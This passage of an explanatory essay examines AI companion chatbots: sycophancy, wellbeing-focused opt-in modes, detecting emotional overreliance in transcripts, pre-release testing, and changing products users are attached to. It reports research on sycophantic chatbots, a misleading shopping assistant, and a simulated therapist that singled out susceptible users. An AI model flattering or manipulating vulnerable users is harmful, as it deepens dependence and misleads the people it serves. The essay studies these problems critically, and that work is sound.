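This version still treats a fall of 50 points like a fall of 10, and it would allow isolated users to suffer all the harm. A developer could set further limits for very large falls and for vulnerable groups. But each limit concerns rare events, so checking it takes thousands of people and many months. Such constraints are therefore better suited to deciding whether to release or keep a model than to guiding every step of its training.

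Kanwal and Tran propose maximising wellbeing instead, while limiting changes in preference, but they offer a mathematical sketch, not a tested training method. The sketch usefully separates the replies a model chooses from the interaction that designers build around the model, including how the product frames options and asks for input. For example, an app could send lonely users notifications at midnight even if the model's replies met every limit.

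### A mode that users choose

In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Anderson and colleagues argue that providers should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimised and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. They report no experiments but propose three principles: reward later outcomes as well as momentary approval, let users choose the assistant's role, and avoid paternalism by explaining any pushback and letting users overrule it.

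The roles they suggest are a concierge that does as asked, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach that challenges her. The evening user might want a concierge for train tickets and a coach for the quarrel with her sister. The mode would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance or signs of lost sleep. It could then slow down, name the pattern and offer a different role before suggesting outside help.

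The people who would benefit most from an opt-in mode may not choose it. Most participants in the three-way comparison chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels also influence choices, so an opt-in mode hidden in a settings menu would protect very few people.

An opt-in mode is also hard to evaluate, because people who choose a coach probably differ from people who don't. A provider could avoid this problem by offering the mode to a random half of users and comparing the two halves, including the people who declined the offer. If 20% accepted and their wellbeing rose by 0.2 SD, average wellbeing in the half offered the mode would rise by 0.04 SD. The provider would need about 9,800 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a number a large company could easily reach.

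Anderson and colleagues argue that if a company tried to get the same result more cheaply by writing new instructions for its existing model, the model's training would keep working against those instructions. The preparatory tests for the relationship-seeking trial give this some support, since simulated users easily got chatbots to abandon written instructions to be warm.

Companies may object that a cooler model will lose users to a warmer rival. Anderson and colleagues reply that the default mode need not change, but then most users would keep the model that caused the concern. A better reply is that a chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with everything users say. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot's agreement affected people's willingness to make amends, but a friendly tone made no significant difference. The honest shopping assistant also received nearly the same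 immediate ratings as the misleading one.

Neither result shows that a more honest companion would keep its users for a year. If it wouldn't, a company that made the change alone would lose its most dependent customers to competitors, and only industry-wide rules would help those customers. Anderson and colleagues make a milder request, asking providers to disclose what each mode optimises for so that users and auditors can compare its behaviour with its advertising.

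### Spotting overreliance in transcripts

A company could look for users who are coming to rely on a model too much, instead of changing how the model treats everyone. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. It defines emotional overreliance as reliance that grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy, and lists 14 behaviours that might indicate it. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, and about 11% showed signs of harm connected with the user's relationship with the chatbot.

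The 63% figure probably overstates how common overreliance is. Sharing private details and treating the AI as a genuine companion made up 62% of all instances, and many people do both without relying on a chatbot too much. Emotional dependence appeared in only 16 of the 114 conversations, and compulsive return in one. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour shows that a relationship is harmful.

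They then tested whether three openly available language models could find the behaviours. At least one set-up met their standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. None met it for the two rarest, which had six instances between them. These results are probably optimistic, because the team used the same conversations to choose the best of many set-ups for each behaviour and to score it.

The tests also contained one message showing emotional dependence for every four that didn't, a far higher share than a company would see in practice. Suppose a detector catches 80% of messages that show emotional dependence and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In the test mixture, 80% of its flags would be right. Across the whole collection, only 1.4% of users' messages showed emotional dependence, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. Ordinary chat might cause fewer false alarms, since the team deliberately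 made half of the test messages without emotional dependence difficult. Requiring a repeated pattern before acting, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, would also help.

Researchers have proposed that chatbots respond gently at first and do more as evidence of over-reliance grows. If a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, it could ask what she thinks before giving an opinion. If she starts to describe it as the only one who understands her, it could encourage her to think of other people to talk to. The researchers haven't tested these responses, and even good advice can go badly. In one conversation, a chatbot encouraged a participant to see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one and was coming to hate herself.

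Detection can also cause harm. A false alarm can interrupt a relationship that someone finds supportive, so Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that high-stakes decisions should never rely on automated detection alone. They also warn that companies could use the same signals to increase engagement. A stored label marking someone as dependent would make it easier for a model to single out susceptible users, as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist did.

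### Testing for reliance before release

Before anyone uses a model, developers can also test whether it invites reliance. Anderson and colleagues recommend testing over many turns whether repeated conversations entrench a belief or deepen reliance, and repeating the same scenarios after every major update. They also recommend checking whether the model challenges or flatters some groups of users more than others.

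*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are working on such tests. They are studying court documents from cases of alleged chatbot harm to learn how attachments develop, and exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Using simulated users would avoid exposing real people to possible harm. But court cases come from the extreme end of use, so simulated users modelled on them may not represent someone whose life is slowly getting emptier.

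A good score on a test of this kind shows that the model's replies meet the developer's standard, but not that users rely on it less. If a new model halves the share of replies that encourage exclusivity, users' reliance might fall by half, or it might not fall at all because they return mainly for comfort. Counting attached users, as OpenAI has done, comes closer to measuring reliance, but the count changes whenever the mix of users changes. A developer could test whether better replies reduce reliance by releasing the new model to a random group first and comparing their later reliance with that of users who still have the old one.

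### Changing a companion that people already love

Any of these remedies would alter a product that some people are attached to. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of a companion app called Soulmate, in which users described losing a relationship and some reported grief, anxiety and poor sleep. One participant in their own study complained that an AI partner had stopped sending messages and poems, and took this as a sign that it cared less. Users were similarly distressed when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

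Users might find smaller changes in warmth easier to bear if they were told in advance and could choose the pace, but gradual change could also prolong their distress or give them time to move to another app. A company could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to different speeds of change and following them for some months, including those who leave. It could avoid the problem for new users by making sure its AI never courts them.
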